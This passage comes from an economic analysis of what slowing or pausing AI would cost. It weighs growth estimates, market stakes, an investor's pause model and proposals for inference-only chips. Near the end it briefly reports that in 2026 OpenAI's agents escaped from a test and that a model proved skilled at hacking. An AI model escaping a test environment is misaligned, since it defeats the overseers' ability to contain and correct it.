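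| Supersonic airliner, United States | 1971 | Money already spent, mostly by the government | Nearly $1 billion | Under 0.1% |
| Nuclear power, United States | 1982 | Money spent on cancelled reactors | $10 billion | 0.3% |
| Nuclear power, United States | 1992 | Value of all nuclear plants | $156 billion | 2.4% |
| Nuclear power, Germany | After 2011 | Yearly sales if the reactors had stayed open | $6.6 billion | 0.2% |
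| GM crops, EU | About 2011 | Seed companies' missed yearly sales | €130–270 million | 0.001–0.002% |
| AI, United States | October 2026 | Anthropic's and OpenAI's annualised sales | $131 billion | 0.4% |
| AI, United States | 2026 | One year's investment | $581 billion | 1.8% |
| AI, United States | September 2026 | Gain in market value since 2022 of 20 companies, most tied to AI | About $24 trillion | 75% |

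Only rows that measure the same thing are comparable. Relative to the economy, the two AI developers' yearly sales are nearly twenty times as large as the American CFC producers' were, but only two or three times as large as German nuclear power's. The German figure is the electricity the reactors would have produced, multiplied by economists' estimate of its price.

American nuclear power comes closest to AI in invested capital. Relative to GDP, American companies are investing three-quarters as much in AI in a single year as utilities invested in the plants in the table over more than thirty years. The nuclear figure dates from well after reactor orders collapsed in 1975, so the utilities' stake in that year was probably smaller.

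AI differs most in market value. Investors have added trillions of dollars to the price of companies because they expect AI to succeed, and nothing comparable happened in the earlier cases. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and private investors stayed away from the supersonic airliner.

### From money to political force

President Trump has made AI a central part of his economic agenda. In September 2026, after Amodei argued that AI companies needed more time to strengthen oversight and safeguards, Trump wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to NDTV. China's foreign ministry rejected the proposal too and complained of fearmongering. Any president has a reason to resist a slowdown, because investment and share prices would fall during his term, while much of the harm that restraint might prevent would come later, if at all.

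The industry also spends directly on politics. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group that funds candidates who favour light regulation of AI. It raised $125 million that year, about what American companies will be spending on AI every 75 minutes at the end of 2026. Meta spent around $26 million on lobbying the federal government in 2025, though not all of it concerned AI. With so much at stake, the industry could easily spend many times more.

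AI companies do not all want the same rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Altman and Elon Musk, who develops AI at SpaceX, quickly endorsed Amodei's September proposal. A limit on every company might suit a leading developer, much as DuPont had reason to want its foreign competitors under the same CFC limits. Nvidia and the firms that build data centres would gain less from such a limit because they profit from each new round of investment.

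Anthropic's listing tests how well a company's leaders can resist their own financial interest. Amodei and his six co-founders hold about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the listing price. On the day of the listing, he promised to take as long as necessary to make AI systems safe and wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. This allows them to slow down, but investors can still sell their shares in response.

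Ordinary savers also have a stake in the AI industry, often without choosing to. Someone who put $100 of retirement savings into a fund tracking the S&P 500 in November 2022 would have had about $193 by September 2026, including nearly $70 from the gains of twenty companies, most of them tied to AI. The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against corporate concentration, argues that financiers are also repackaging speculative data-centre debt and selling it to pension funds, retirement accounts and university endowments. It compares this with the mortgage debt behind the 2008 financial crisis. Because savers live in every constituency, politicians have a reason to protect AI companies that they lacked in the case of refrigerant makers.

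Still, a large stake does not guarantee political success. The American nuclear industry had invested heavily in its plants but could not revive orders. American states and municipalities increasingly block new data centres, which directly disturb their neighbours. Goldman nevertheless judged that the Democrats' victories posed only limited risks to AI investment.

### Whether a fall in share prices is a loss to society

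If investors have overvalued AI companies, much of the stake is not a cost of restraint. A fall in share prices does not destroy data centres or models, and people who sold before the fall keep the money that later buyers lose.

Suppose a share trades at $100, but the company's future profits justify a price of only $60. A new restraint lowers those profits so that the share is worth $50, and the news prompts investors to correct their forecasts. The price falls by $50, but the restraint caused only $10 of the loss. Investors would have lost the other $40 anyway when they corrected their forecasts. As with the solvent maker, even the $10 may be a gain for rivals rather than a loss to society.

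The November fall in Nvidia's shares illustrates how loosely share prices follow social value. Part of the fall came after Huang resigned over his personal conduct, and his resignation did not change what the company's chips could do.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has argued that AI has brought no financial payoff to large American companies outside technology. Revenue per worker and profit margins have stayed flat in the S&P 500 when seven big technology companies are excluded. Slok warned in August that the Nasdaq 100 could fall by as much as 50% if AI returns do not justify the spending. Hatzius expects the investment to pay off eventually through higher productivity and profits. Customers seem to agree with him for now. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budget,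 though many expected to wait years for a return.

AI shares no longer look expensive relative to expected profits. In September Nvidia traded at 16 times its expected profits, about half its average over the previous four years, and by December the S&P 500 traded at 17 times, its lowest ratio since 2023. These ratios are reassuring only if companies earn the expected profits, and Nvidia's profits depend on customers who are now spending more than they earn.

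Paper losses can also harm the wider economy. People who feel poorer spend less, lenders become cautious, and investors who borrowed to buy shares may have to sell other assets to repay their loans. In an IMF scenario where AI investment and profits disappoint, world output is 0.4% lower by 2028, or about $500 billion at the world economy's current size, and investment is 1.3% lower. A recent IMF test suggested that banks would remain broadly resilient even if an energy shock and higher inflation came at the same time. However, the IMF warned that heavy borrowing in the industry could make the damage worse.

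## How much economic growth AI restraint could give up

Restraining AI would hurt AI companies and their investors through lost revenue and falling share prices. The larger concern for everyone else is the output the economy would never produce, and economists' estimates of it differ by a factor of hundreds. In the lowest estimates, AI raises American output by about 1% in total over a decade, while in the highest, the economy grows by 10% to 30% every year, compared with about 2% now.

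### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won the Nobel prize in 2024, made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimates AI's effect on total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital and the usual measure of technical progress. He treats the economy as a collection of tasks and multiplies three numbers:

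- About 20% of work, measured by pay, consists of tasks that AI could take over or speed up.
- Companies will find it worthwhile to use AI for about 23% of those tasks within ten years.
- AI will cut the cost of each such task by about 14.4%. Experiments suggest that it saves 27% of the labour cost, and labour is a little over half of the total.

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

The estimate that productivity would be 0.66% higher after ten years relies on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the saving times that part's share of the economy. For example, if a task accounts for 5% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper, total productivity rises by about 0.5%.

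Acemoglu considers a 0.66% productivity gain an upper limit because the experiments mostly tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in June that his estimate was roughly 0.55%, or a 1% to 1.5% increase in GDP. GDP rises more than productivity because companies also invest in more equipment.

He kept this forecast in a 2026 essay, although models had improved faster than he and other experts expected. According to Inc. Russia, his reason was that few ready-made applications yet change how companies produce things. Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* reports that he calls the estimate "no more than a guesstimate". In *No need to run from the robots*, he told Matthew Partridge that he would probably have to rewrite his estimates if companies built AI with general intelligence, which he did not expect within five to ten years. His low figure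 is therefore a forecast for the kind of AI he expects, and is little guide to what more capable systems would be worth.

### Higher estimates from similar methods

Acemoglu's three inputs are all uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. If all three were twice as large, the result would be eight times as large, or about 5.3%. Goldman Sachs economists expected a gain of nearly 10% over a decade. In *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, Martens (2024) attributes Acemoglu's lower estimate to his more cautious assumptions about how many tasks AI will affect, how much it will save, how many new tasks it will create and how much companies will invest.

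Anthropic used records of how people use its model, Claude, to estimate that AI could add 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points to productivity growth each year. Acemoglu estimates about 0.06 points a year. *AI Economics* (2026) explains that both estimates start from the same task-based framework. Anthropic's estimate could easily be too high, because the company sells AI and people tend to use Claude for tasks it does well. The experiments behind Acemoglu's estimate used older models, which would make it too low.

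Another objection, made in *Contra Acemoglu on AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that Acemoglu's estimate counts only two of the four ways he thinks AI could raise productivity. It includes AI taking over tasks from people and helping people with the tasks they keep, but leaves out AI improving tasks that machines already do and creating new kinds of work. Past technologies created many new jobs, so ignoring new work probably makes the estimate too low, though nobody has a good way to forecast how much new work AI will create.

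Official forecasters have stayed near the low end. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), from the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO), projects that the American economy will grow by 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. That includes 0.1 percentage points a year of productivity growth from AI, according to the think tank AEI. Output in 2036 would be 1% higher than without AI, Fortune (2026) reported. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News that he would assume a larger boost, but added, "I don't think anybody can know."

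*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, covered economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasts, and the general public. The median forecast in each group was that the American economy would grow by 2.5% a year, compared with a usual medium-run forecast of 2.0%. The economists gave a 14% chance to very rapid progress, in which AI would surpass people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. If that happened, they expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

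### Assistive and autonomous AI

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two ways of developing AI. In the "Tool World", AI only helps people work. In the "Agent World", AI systems work and do research without supervision, and companies can create as many of them as their computers can run. Sytsma simulated the American economy from 2025 to 2045 a thousand times, choosing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges.

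| | Average growth a year | Median growth a year | Average output in 2045, without AI = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

The gap between the last two rows is a rough measure of what restraint would cost, since a government worried about losing control of AI might allow the kind in Tool World and forbid the kind in Agent World. Sytsma reports that Agent World's economy would be 3.55 times as large as Tool World's in 2045 on average, but a few extreme simulations raise that figure. At the median growth rates of 4.6% for Agent World and 2.0% for Tool World, it would be about 1.65 times as large. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of simulations.

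The results depended most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing power can run. Sytsma varied this number by a factor of a thousand and calls the range highly speculative. He assumed that AI agents would be safe and would reliably work for people, and he left out limits on electricity and the cost of moving displaced workers into other jobs. He presents the results as an upper bound on the economic gains. A government choosing between the two kinds of AI would have to subtract any harm the agents did.

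### How growth could reach 10% to 30% a year

Sytsma cites work by Davidson, by Erdil and Besiroğlu, and by Korinek and Suh on what would happen to the economy if AI could replace almost all human labour. In an ordinary economy, investing in more machines brings smaller and smaller gains because there are not enough people to operate them. If machines could also do people's work, a country could double its output by doubling its machines, because that would double both its equipment and its workforce.

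In that case, growth depends on the share of output that people reinvest (s), the yearly output of each dollar of machines (y), and the fraction of machines that wear out or become obsolete each year (δ).

growth = s × y − δ

If people reinvest 25% of output, each dollar of machines produces a dollar of output a year, and 15% of the machines need replacing each year (the rate Sytsma assumes for computing equipment), output grows 10% a year and doubles about every seven years. If people instead reinvest 30% and each dollar of machines produces $1.50 a year, output grows 30% a year and doubles in under three years.

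These models assume AI that can do nearly everything, including physical work, and are not evidence that it soon will. y would also fall if the land, metals or electricity needed for all those machines became scarce. The economists in the survey imagined AI that was better than people at many tasks, a much weaker condition than replacing almost all labour, so their 3.5% does not directly contradict the models.

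### Two assumptions behind the disagreement

Much of the range between 0.55% in a decade and 30% a year comes from two assumptions. One is about the tasks AI cannot do. Suppose producing anything requires a fixed mix of tasks, and AI makes some of them free and instantaneous while people do the rest as before. If AI does a share a of the original work, output can rise to at most 1 / (1 − a) times its former level.

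| Share of work AI does | Maximum output, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Even perfect automation of a fifth of the economy would raise output by only a quarter. Tractors and fertiliser, for example, made farmers far more productive, but food became cheap and farming shrank to a small part of the economy, so further improvements in farming now add little to growth. AI could raise output more if people can replace expensive tasks with cheap ones, for example by watching a recorded lecture instead of hiring a tutor. Sytsma cites Aghion, Jones and Jones, who found that such bottlenecks might hold down growth even when AI automates much of research.

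The other assumption concerns whether AI speeds up research. AI that only makes existing work cheaper raises the level of output, and growth returns to normal once companies have finished adopting it. AI that speeds up invention could raise growth for much longer. Economists at the Federal Reserve compared the first kind to a light bulb, which gives a one-time gain, and the second to a microscope, which leads to further discoveries, or a dynamo, which led to many other inventions. Fortune (2025) reports that they thought AI would most likely bring a noteworthy gain in the level of productivity, with a wide range of possible outcomes.

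In a simple version of the models Sytsma draws on, the growth rate of technology is

growth = λ × R / A^φ

where A is the current level of technology, R is the number of researchers, λ is a constant and φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. Sytsma cites estimates of φ around 0.5. With that value, each time technology doubles, a country needs 41% more researchers just to keep it improving at the same rate.

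Human researchers are scarce and take decades to train. In Tool World, AI makes each of them 1.1 to 1.9 times as productive, a limited gain. In Agent World, companies can add researchers by buying computers. Sytsma found little extra growth in simulations where AI agents made up less than a quarter of researchers. Where they made up 90% or more, Agent World's annual growth rate was over 30 percentage points higher than Tool World's by 2045.

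Research is also slowed by real-world tests. Chemists have to run experiments and doctors have to wait to see whether patients recover, and Sytsma acknowledges that the time this takes could slow even superintelligent researchers. This matters for restraint because the very high growth that makes a delay look expensive comes from the autonomous AI that people who want restraint fear most. Limits on that kind of AI would leave most of the gains Acemoglu estimates intact.

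### What productivity figures show so far

AI clearly helps people with particular tasks. The economist Alex Imas reviewed the evidence in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* and found gains ranging from modest to more than 50%, usually largest for less experienced workers. But he found no convincing signs of these gains in economy-wide figures.

American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, which optimists took as a sign of AI's effect. Some of that growth could come from companies working their existing staff and machines harder. Delo's *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije* reports that after the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco adjusted for this, productivity was only 0.2% higher than a year earlier. During the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, output per hour grew by about 3% a year.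 The 2025 figures predate the most capable current models, and one quarter is too short to judge a technology by.

Acemoglu says that most companies using AI are not seeing real gains. He cites engineers who spend much of their time correcting AI-written code, and doctors who do worse when they try to combine AI's advice with their own judgement. Slok found flat profit margins and revenue per worker at large companies outside technology, which fits this account.

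Bottlenecks within a job can turn large gains on a task into small gains for a company. Suppose a programming team spends a third of its time writing code and the rest deciding what to build, testing it and fixing it. If AI lets the team write code three times as fast, a 200% gain, each product takes two-ninths less time and the team can release about 29% more products. If customers do not want the additional products, the company's profits may not rise at all.

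Weak results now do not rule out strong ones later. Martens describes earlier research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that companies adopting software had to pay up front for training and reorganisation. Their measured productivity fell at first and rose later, in a J-shaped curve. Current statistics are evidence against the idea that AI is already transforming the economy, but companies would report much the same results whether they were early in such a curve or were never going to gain much from AI.

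### What one year's delay would cost

Under the delay formula, a one-year delay costs one year of AI's full benefit. If the benefit never levels off, the loss equals the benefit in the last year counted, which is year twenty in the table.

The calculation uses American GDP of about $32 trillion, derived from the spending figures in CBO (2026). It keeps the rest of the economy at that size as a rough substitute for discounting. The range for Anthropic is based on the assumption that its yearly boost lasts for ten years and then stops.

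| Estimate | Gain in output from AI | Loss from a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Low: CBO | 1% by 2036 | $0.3 trillion |
| Low: Acemoglu, upper end | 1.5% after 10 years | $0.5 trillion |
| Middle: Goldman Sachs | Nearly 10% after 10 years | About $3 trillion |
| Middle: Anthropic | 7% to 20% after 10 years | $2 trillion to $6 trillion |
| High: Sytsma, growth 2.6 points a year faster than with tools | 67% after 20 years | $21 trillion |
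| Extreme: growth 10 points a year faster | 570% after 20 years | $180 trillion |

The loss in the last row is more than 500 times the loss in the first. If AI added 30 points of growth a year, the same calculation would give a loss of about 190 times current American GDP, which is too far outside experience to mean much in dollars. Counting forty years instead of twenty would raise the loss in Sytsma's row from $21 trillion to about $57 trillion but leave the first four rows unchanged.

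Sytsma estimated how much the economy would gain if AI agents could start making more of themselves one year earlier. At a discount rate of 8%, the median gain was 0.6 of a year's GDP, or about $19 trillion, and the middle 90% of simulations ranged from 0.2 to 3.8. His method subtracts each year's output from the next year's, so it also counts growth that would have happened without AI. In an economy growing by 1.8% a year without AI, the same calculation would give about 0.2. The part of his median that comes from AI is therefore closer to 0.4, or $13 trillion.

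These costs assume that restraint delays all the benefits in each estimate. A pause in training new models would delay much less of Acemoglu's or the CBO's gains, because those depend mainly on how quickly companies adopt AI that can do fairly simple office work.

### The case that delay is costly

Opponents of a pause often argue that delaying a permanent rise in growth costs more each year because growth compounds. Small differences in growth explain much of the gap between rich and poor countries. Someone who would accept a few months' delay for a small safety benefit may not have counted the losses in later years.

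The arithmetic is right, but the large dollar loss amounts to one year's progress. With the delay, the economy would reach the size in 2046 that it would otherwise have reached in 2045. The delay costs the most dollars in the scenarios where people become richest, and an extra thousand dollars matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. A $21 trillion loss spread over twenty years of rapid growth would therefore hurt people less than the same loss today.

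This reply assumes the delay ends. The American ban on supersonic flight over land has lasted more than fifty years, and the country's reactor builders have not recovered the skills they lost. If a one-year pause turned into twenty years of strict limits, the cost would be about twenty times as high in the first four rows of the table and could be far higher in the others.

Another argument compares pausing AI with pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many, but most of the inventions of the following century depended on it. People who favour a pause often say they support technology in general and want a single exception. If AI comes to do most research and produce most growth, that exception will cover almost all technological progress and growth.

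The comparison is strong if AI can replace most human labour, and much weaker if other tasks hold it back. Acemoglu uses electricity to argue nearly the opposite. Power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but only about half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s. Companies had to redesign their factories before they gained much from it, and he thinks AI could spread even more slowly. If adoption took forty years for such reasons, a year without better generators might have delayed the benefits by less than a year, because factory owners could have spent it learning to use the generators they had.

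GDP is also an incomplete measure of what people would gain or lose. Acemoglu warns that some of the new work AI creates could be harmful, such as designing programs that manipulate people online. Companies would pay for that work, so it would add to GDP while making people worse off. GDP also misses some benefits, since a free chatbot that answers a medical question well adds almost nothing to it.

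Growth forecasts reveal little about who would get the money. Brothers Judd Blog's *Subtracting Labor and Energy Costs* (2026) quotes an article by Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron, who predict that AI will eventually add about $2 trillion to output and eliminate about 20 million American jobs. That is about $100,000 of extra output for each lost job, enough to compensate most of the workers if the government taxed it and paid it to them. But if AI progress is very rapid, the economists in the survey expect the richest 10% of Americans to hold 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, the most since 1939, and the share of adults working or looking for work to fall to 55%. Most people would lose less from a delay if the gains were shared unevenly, but governments could also respond with taxes and payments while letting AI develop.

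The hardest argument to answer is that delaying AI could delay medical treatments. About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually led to treatments that prevented 1% of those deaths, a figure chosen only for illustration, a one-year delay would result in about 600,000 additional deaths. That is more than twice the 273,000 deaths Lang thought steady nuclear construction would have prevented in 2015. A one-year delay in a cure also does more harm than a one-year delay in a pay rise, because people who die in that year never benefit from the cure.

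A pause in training general models might delay new medicines by less than its own length. Researchers could keep using existing models, and companies would still have to spend years testing each drug on patients, which AI cannot yet do for them. A restraint could also exempt specialised medical systems. Sytsma notes that the physicist Max Tegmark, who wants to avoid AI with general intelligence, thinks controllable tools could still bring transformative advances in health care. But if the largest medical advances would come from large numbers of autonomous AI researchers, exempting tools would prevent only some of the deaths caused by delaying new medicines.

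## What an AI pause would cost

A pause in training frontier models would delay only the benefits that need new models. No government has yet forced its AI companies to stop training, so the evidence on cost comes from one investor's model, a few plans, and some short, voluntary halts by companies in 2026.

### A two-year pause from 2028

In May 2026 the investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor estimated how an AI pause would affect share prices. He wanted to protect his own AI-heavy portfolio and to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause. He has also donated to groups preparing for a pause.

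In his scenario, accidents and job losses persuade governments in late 2027 that AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. An international agency limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Progress slows to a fifth of its former pace, and companies cut their spending on training by 90%.

| Companies | Value before the pause, trillions of dollars | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
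|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | 8 | 56% | 50% |
| Largest data-centre companies | 22 | 34% | 24% |
| Developers of frontier models | 3 | 69% | 64% |
| AI applications | 4 | 44% | 34% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | 35 | 12% | 0.6% |
| Total | 72 | 27.8% | 17.6% |

The estimated immediate loss from a pause is about $20 trillion, or 60% of a year's American GDP. After a year it shrinks to $12.7 trillion, and more than half of the recovery comes from companies that have little to do with AI. The estimate assumes that investors briefly overreact and that those who borrowed to buy shares have to sell. It also puts interest rates in 2029 at about 7% with a pause and 11% without one, because AI companies would borrow less. Lower rates make future profits worth more today, which helps every other company.

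His central assumption is that without a pause, yearly economic growth would climb to 30% by 2040. He describes this more as a guess at what investors will believe in 2028 than as his own forecast. If world growth rose in a straight line from 3% now to 30% in 2040, the world economy would be about nine times its present size by then.

Investors in 2026 do not seem to expect anything like that. The S&P 500 was worth about $68 trillion in September, slightly less than the $72 trillion he assumes for just before the pause. Shares can lose only the growth already priced into them, so a pause would probably cost investors less than his model predicts unless their expectations rise a great deal first.

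### Why most of the loss comes after the pause

He also estimates that the pause would cost AI companies $112 trillion of revenue in present value. The table gives his revenue forecasts for selected years, in trillions of dollars.

| Year | Without a pause | With a pause | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 2028 | 1.52 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 2029 | 2.43 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 2030 | 3.84 | 1.67 | 2.17 |
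| 2035 | 32.42 | 7.39 | 25.03 |
| 2040 | 200.55 | 25.97 | 174.57 |

Before discounting, the differences from 2028 to 2040 add up to about $543 trillion. The two years of the pause account for $1.8 trillion of that, or about 0.3%, while the last three years account for 70%. Revenue barely falls during the pause because customers use existing models more as computing power gets cheaper, and it grows by a third in 2029.

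The later losses have two causes. Revenue restarts from half the level it would have reached, which lowers it in every later year. He also assumes that governments keep some rules after 2029, which slow AI progress to half its unrestricted speed. In his table, revenue then grows at 65% of the rate it would otherwise have had. By 2040 it reaches the level it would have reached in about mid-2034 without a pause, so the two-year pause and the later rules together delay revenue by about five and a half years.

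If revenue had instead grown at the unrestricted rate from 2030, the undiscounted loss would have been about $326 trillion. The rules that follow the pause account for the remaining 40% of his total.

Progress might also be faster than normal after a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an AI company whose computing power keeps growing while it waits. The company makes up some of the lost time afterwards, so the period in which AI takes over AI research is delayed in ending by less than the length of the pause. That would make the pause cheaper but also create a safety problem. The paper cites a warning from the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios of AI's future, that computing power left unused under an agreement could lead to a very fast burst of progress when the agreement ends.

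The $112 trillion is lost revenue. Society's loss could be larger, because the figure leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. It could also be smaller, because the figure counts some dollars more than once if it includes both AI services and the chips and cloud services they rely on. The model's output also lists an "implied" $840 trillion loss of market value for the AI sector. That is more than eleven times the value he gives the entire S&P 500, so it cannot be a real loss.

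### What changes the estimate

He calls some of his assumptions fairly arbitrary and reports how the immediate fall in the S&P 500 changes when he varies each one.

| Assumption | Low setting | Central | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of economic growth depends on AI | −22.5% | −27.8% | −31.8% |
| Share of AI's near-term value that needs new training runs (25%, 50%, 80%) | −22.2% | −27.8% | −31.2% |
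| Strictness of rules after the pause (progress at 75%, 50%, 30% of normal speed) | −24.5% | −27.8% | −30.3% |
| Yearly growth in computing power (40%, 63% slowing to 40%, 80%) | −24.1% | −27.8% | −30.8% |
| Length of the pause (1, 2, 4 years) | −27.5% | −27.8% | −29.6% |
| Amount of easily automated work still left for AI | −27.1% | −27.8% | −28.4% |

When he lowers both of the first two assumptions together, the fall is 18.9%, and when he raises both it is 35.9%.

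The length of the pause hardly matters in his model. Under the simple formula for delay, a four-year pause costs four times as much as a one-year pause, but here the fall in share prices grows only from 27.5% to 29.6%. Most of the fall comes from the initial panic and from investors' doubt that governments will ever allow full speed again. These reactions are plausible for an international treaty, but the model would be a poor guide to a pause of a few months that investors trusted to end on time.

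He expects the losses to create "medium-sized political pressures" to weaken a pause, and voters worried about their jobs to push the other way.

### Plans that keep existing models in use

Running a model to answer requests is called inference, and it uses the same kinds of chips as training. Several plans would stop or slow training and use the chips for inference instead, so that companies keep earning money.

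*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, describes the simplest version of a pause. The US government would require companies to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, and any chips they could not use that way would sit idle. A milder version would require 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the companies publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Researchers could still make existing models cheaper to run. The project counts this as a weakness because it makes the pause less complete, but it would also lower the pause's cost.

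AI Futures Project's larger plan is *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, a scenario that the group recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China cooperate, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers". Rodriguez and Cox report that the scenario's economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033. Countries limit growth to one doubling a year by capping computing power and trading permits for it. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the government distributes the proceeds as a dividend.

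Plan A is a poor guide to the cost of freezing AI at its present level, because the growth it projects comes from models much better than today's. The plan stops progress only in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms top human experts and costs less than they do. Restraint looks cheap in the scenario because the economy still nearly doubles in a single year, which most of the economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute would consider very unlikely.

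In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years, which would freeze AI much earlier. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher and co-author, told Nautilus that training requires certain operations that such chips would restrict. Governments would register existing chips and, until those wore out or were replaced, check that nobody was using them for training. The plan assumes the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other is doing so.

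In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Holliday, the economist Barry Eichengreen and the statistician Will Fithian argue that countries would keep the benefits of inference during a pause, and chip factories would have a new product, inference-only chips. One kind has a single model built into its circuits. These chips already exist, but few companies want them because developers replace their models so often.

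Suppose such a chip costs $300 million to design and saves $50 million a month in running costs. If customers move to a newer model after four months, the designer loses $100 million. If a pause keeps the model in use for three years, the chip saves $1.8 billion in running costs. A pause could therefore make AI cheaper to use, though not more capable. The researchers would also allow training-capable chips for declared work in internationally supervised "scientific preserves", which could reduce the harm to medical research.

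### How much value needs new models

All these plans rely on existing models having a lot of unused value. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that people have barely begun to use the AI they have, and that today's models alone could transform science, medicine and the economy. Semafor's columnist similarly expects existing capabilities to support years of growth once there are enough data centres. Neither gives a number. Charlie Guthmann's *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* (September 2026) asks how much slower GDP would grow during a pause if everyone could use a leading model, adjust it modestly and build better software and workflows around it. Guthmann had not seen a great analysis of this.

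The history of adoption supports the optimists, who expect existing models to keep producing gains during a pause. Electricity took decades to change factories, and Acemoglu blames AI's weak results so far on a lack of ready-made applications, which companies could build during a pause. But some jobs need more reliability than existing models have, and building new software around the models may not be enough. AI companies' sales have grown quickly, but the companies have released new models so often that it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from better models and how much from customers learning to use them.

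The delay formula can include this uncertainty. If a share n of AI's yearly benefit B needs models that nobody has trained yet, a pause of d years costs

loss = d × n × B

The only published range for n available here is the investor's 25% to 80%, which he chose by judgement and applied to AI's near-term value. The table uses his range and two of the earlier estimates of B for the United States, $0.3 trillion a year from the CBO and about $3 trillion from Goldman Sachs. Losses are in trillions of dollars.

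| Estimate of AI's benefit | Length of pause | n = 25% | n = 50% | n = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 2 years | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| CBO | 10 years | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2 years | 1.5 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Goldman Sachs | 10 years | 7.5 | 15 | 24 |

The right-hand columns probably suit the ten-year pause better. Companies would find the most valuable uses of existing models first, so a growing share of the remaining benefit would require new models.

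The table also leaves out the scenarios in which AI does most research. In Sytsma's simulations, those scenarios require AI agents that work without supervision. These plans are meant to hold back such agents, so n would be close to 100%. At his median growth rates, delaying the agents by ten years would cost about $160 trillion over the following two decades, or five years of current American GDP. A ten-year freeze therefore costs little if AI is a useful office tool, but an enormous amount if AI could replace human researchers and people could control it.

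Some researchers want to use a pause to spread existing AI faster. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose thresholds for when automated AI research becomes too dangerous. Past a threshold, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing models. The researchers are not sure that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the costs, so they look for measures that would be worth taking either way.

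### Whether a pause would cause a recession

Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, has argued that investors could pull back from AI without causing a recession. This is plausible because imports reduce how much AI investment adds to growth. Goldman expects a $500 billion rise in AI investment during 2027 to add only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. If a pause made investment fall by $500 billion instead, growth would lose that boost and about as much again. An economy that would have grown by 2% would grow by roughly 0.8% to 1.6%.

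A large fall in share prices could do more damage than the fall in investment. If people cut their spending by two cents for each dollar of wealth they lost, an illustrative rate, a $20 trillion fall would reduce spending by $400 billion, or about 1.3% of GDP. Together, the falls in investment and spending would leave growth close to zero. American shares lost about a quarter as much value between September and early December 2026, which at the same rate would reduce spending by only 0.3% of GDP.

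Borrowing could make the damage from a pause worse. *After the AI Crash* (2026) argues that the economy depends so heavily on AI investment, and that the investment's financing is so opaque, that a market correction could resemble the 2008 recession more than the dot-com bust. The IMF's recent test suggests that banks could withstand a severe shock, but much of the lending now comes from bond investors and private funds. Governments could reduce the risk by announcing a pause well in advance, so that companies stop signing contracts for data centres that they would need only for training.

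### The halts of 2026

AI companies stopped or delayed work several times in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security, after its agents had escaped from a test and its next model, Astra, had proved very good at hacking. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), OpenAI had also delayed the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request and under protest. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

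On 30 November Amodei proposed laws to slow AI but still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). In the proposal, he wrote that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) by at least six weeks.

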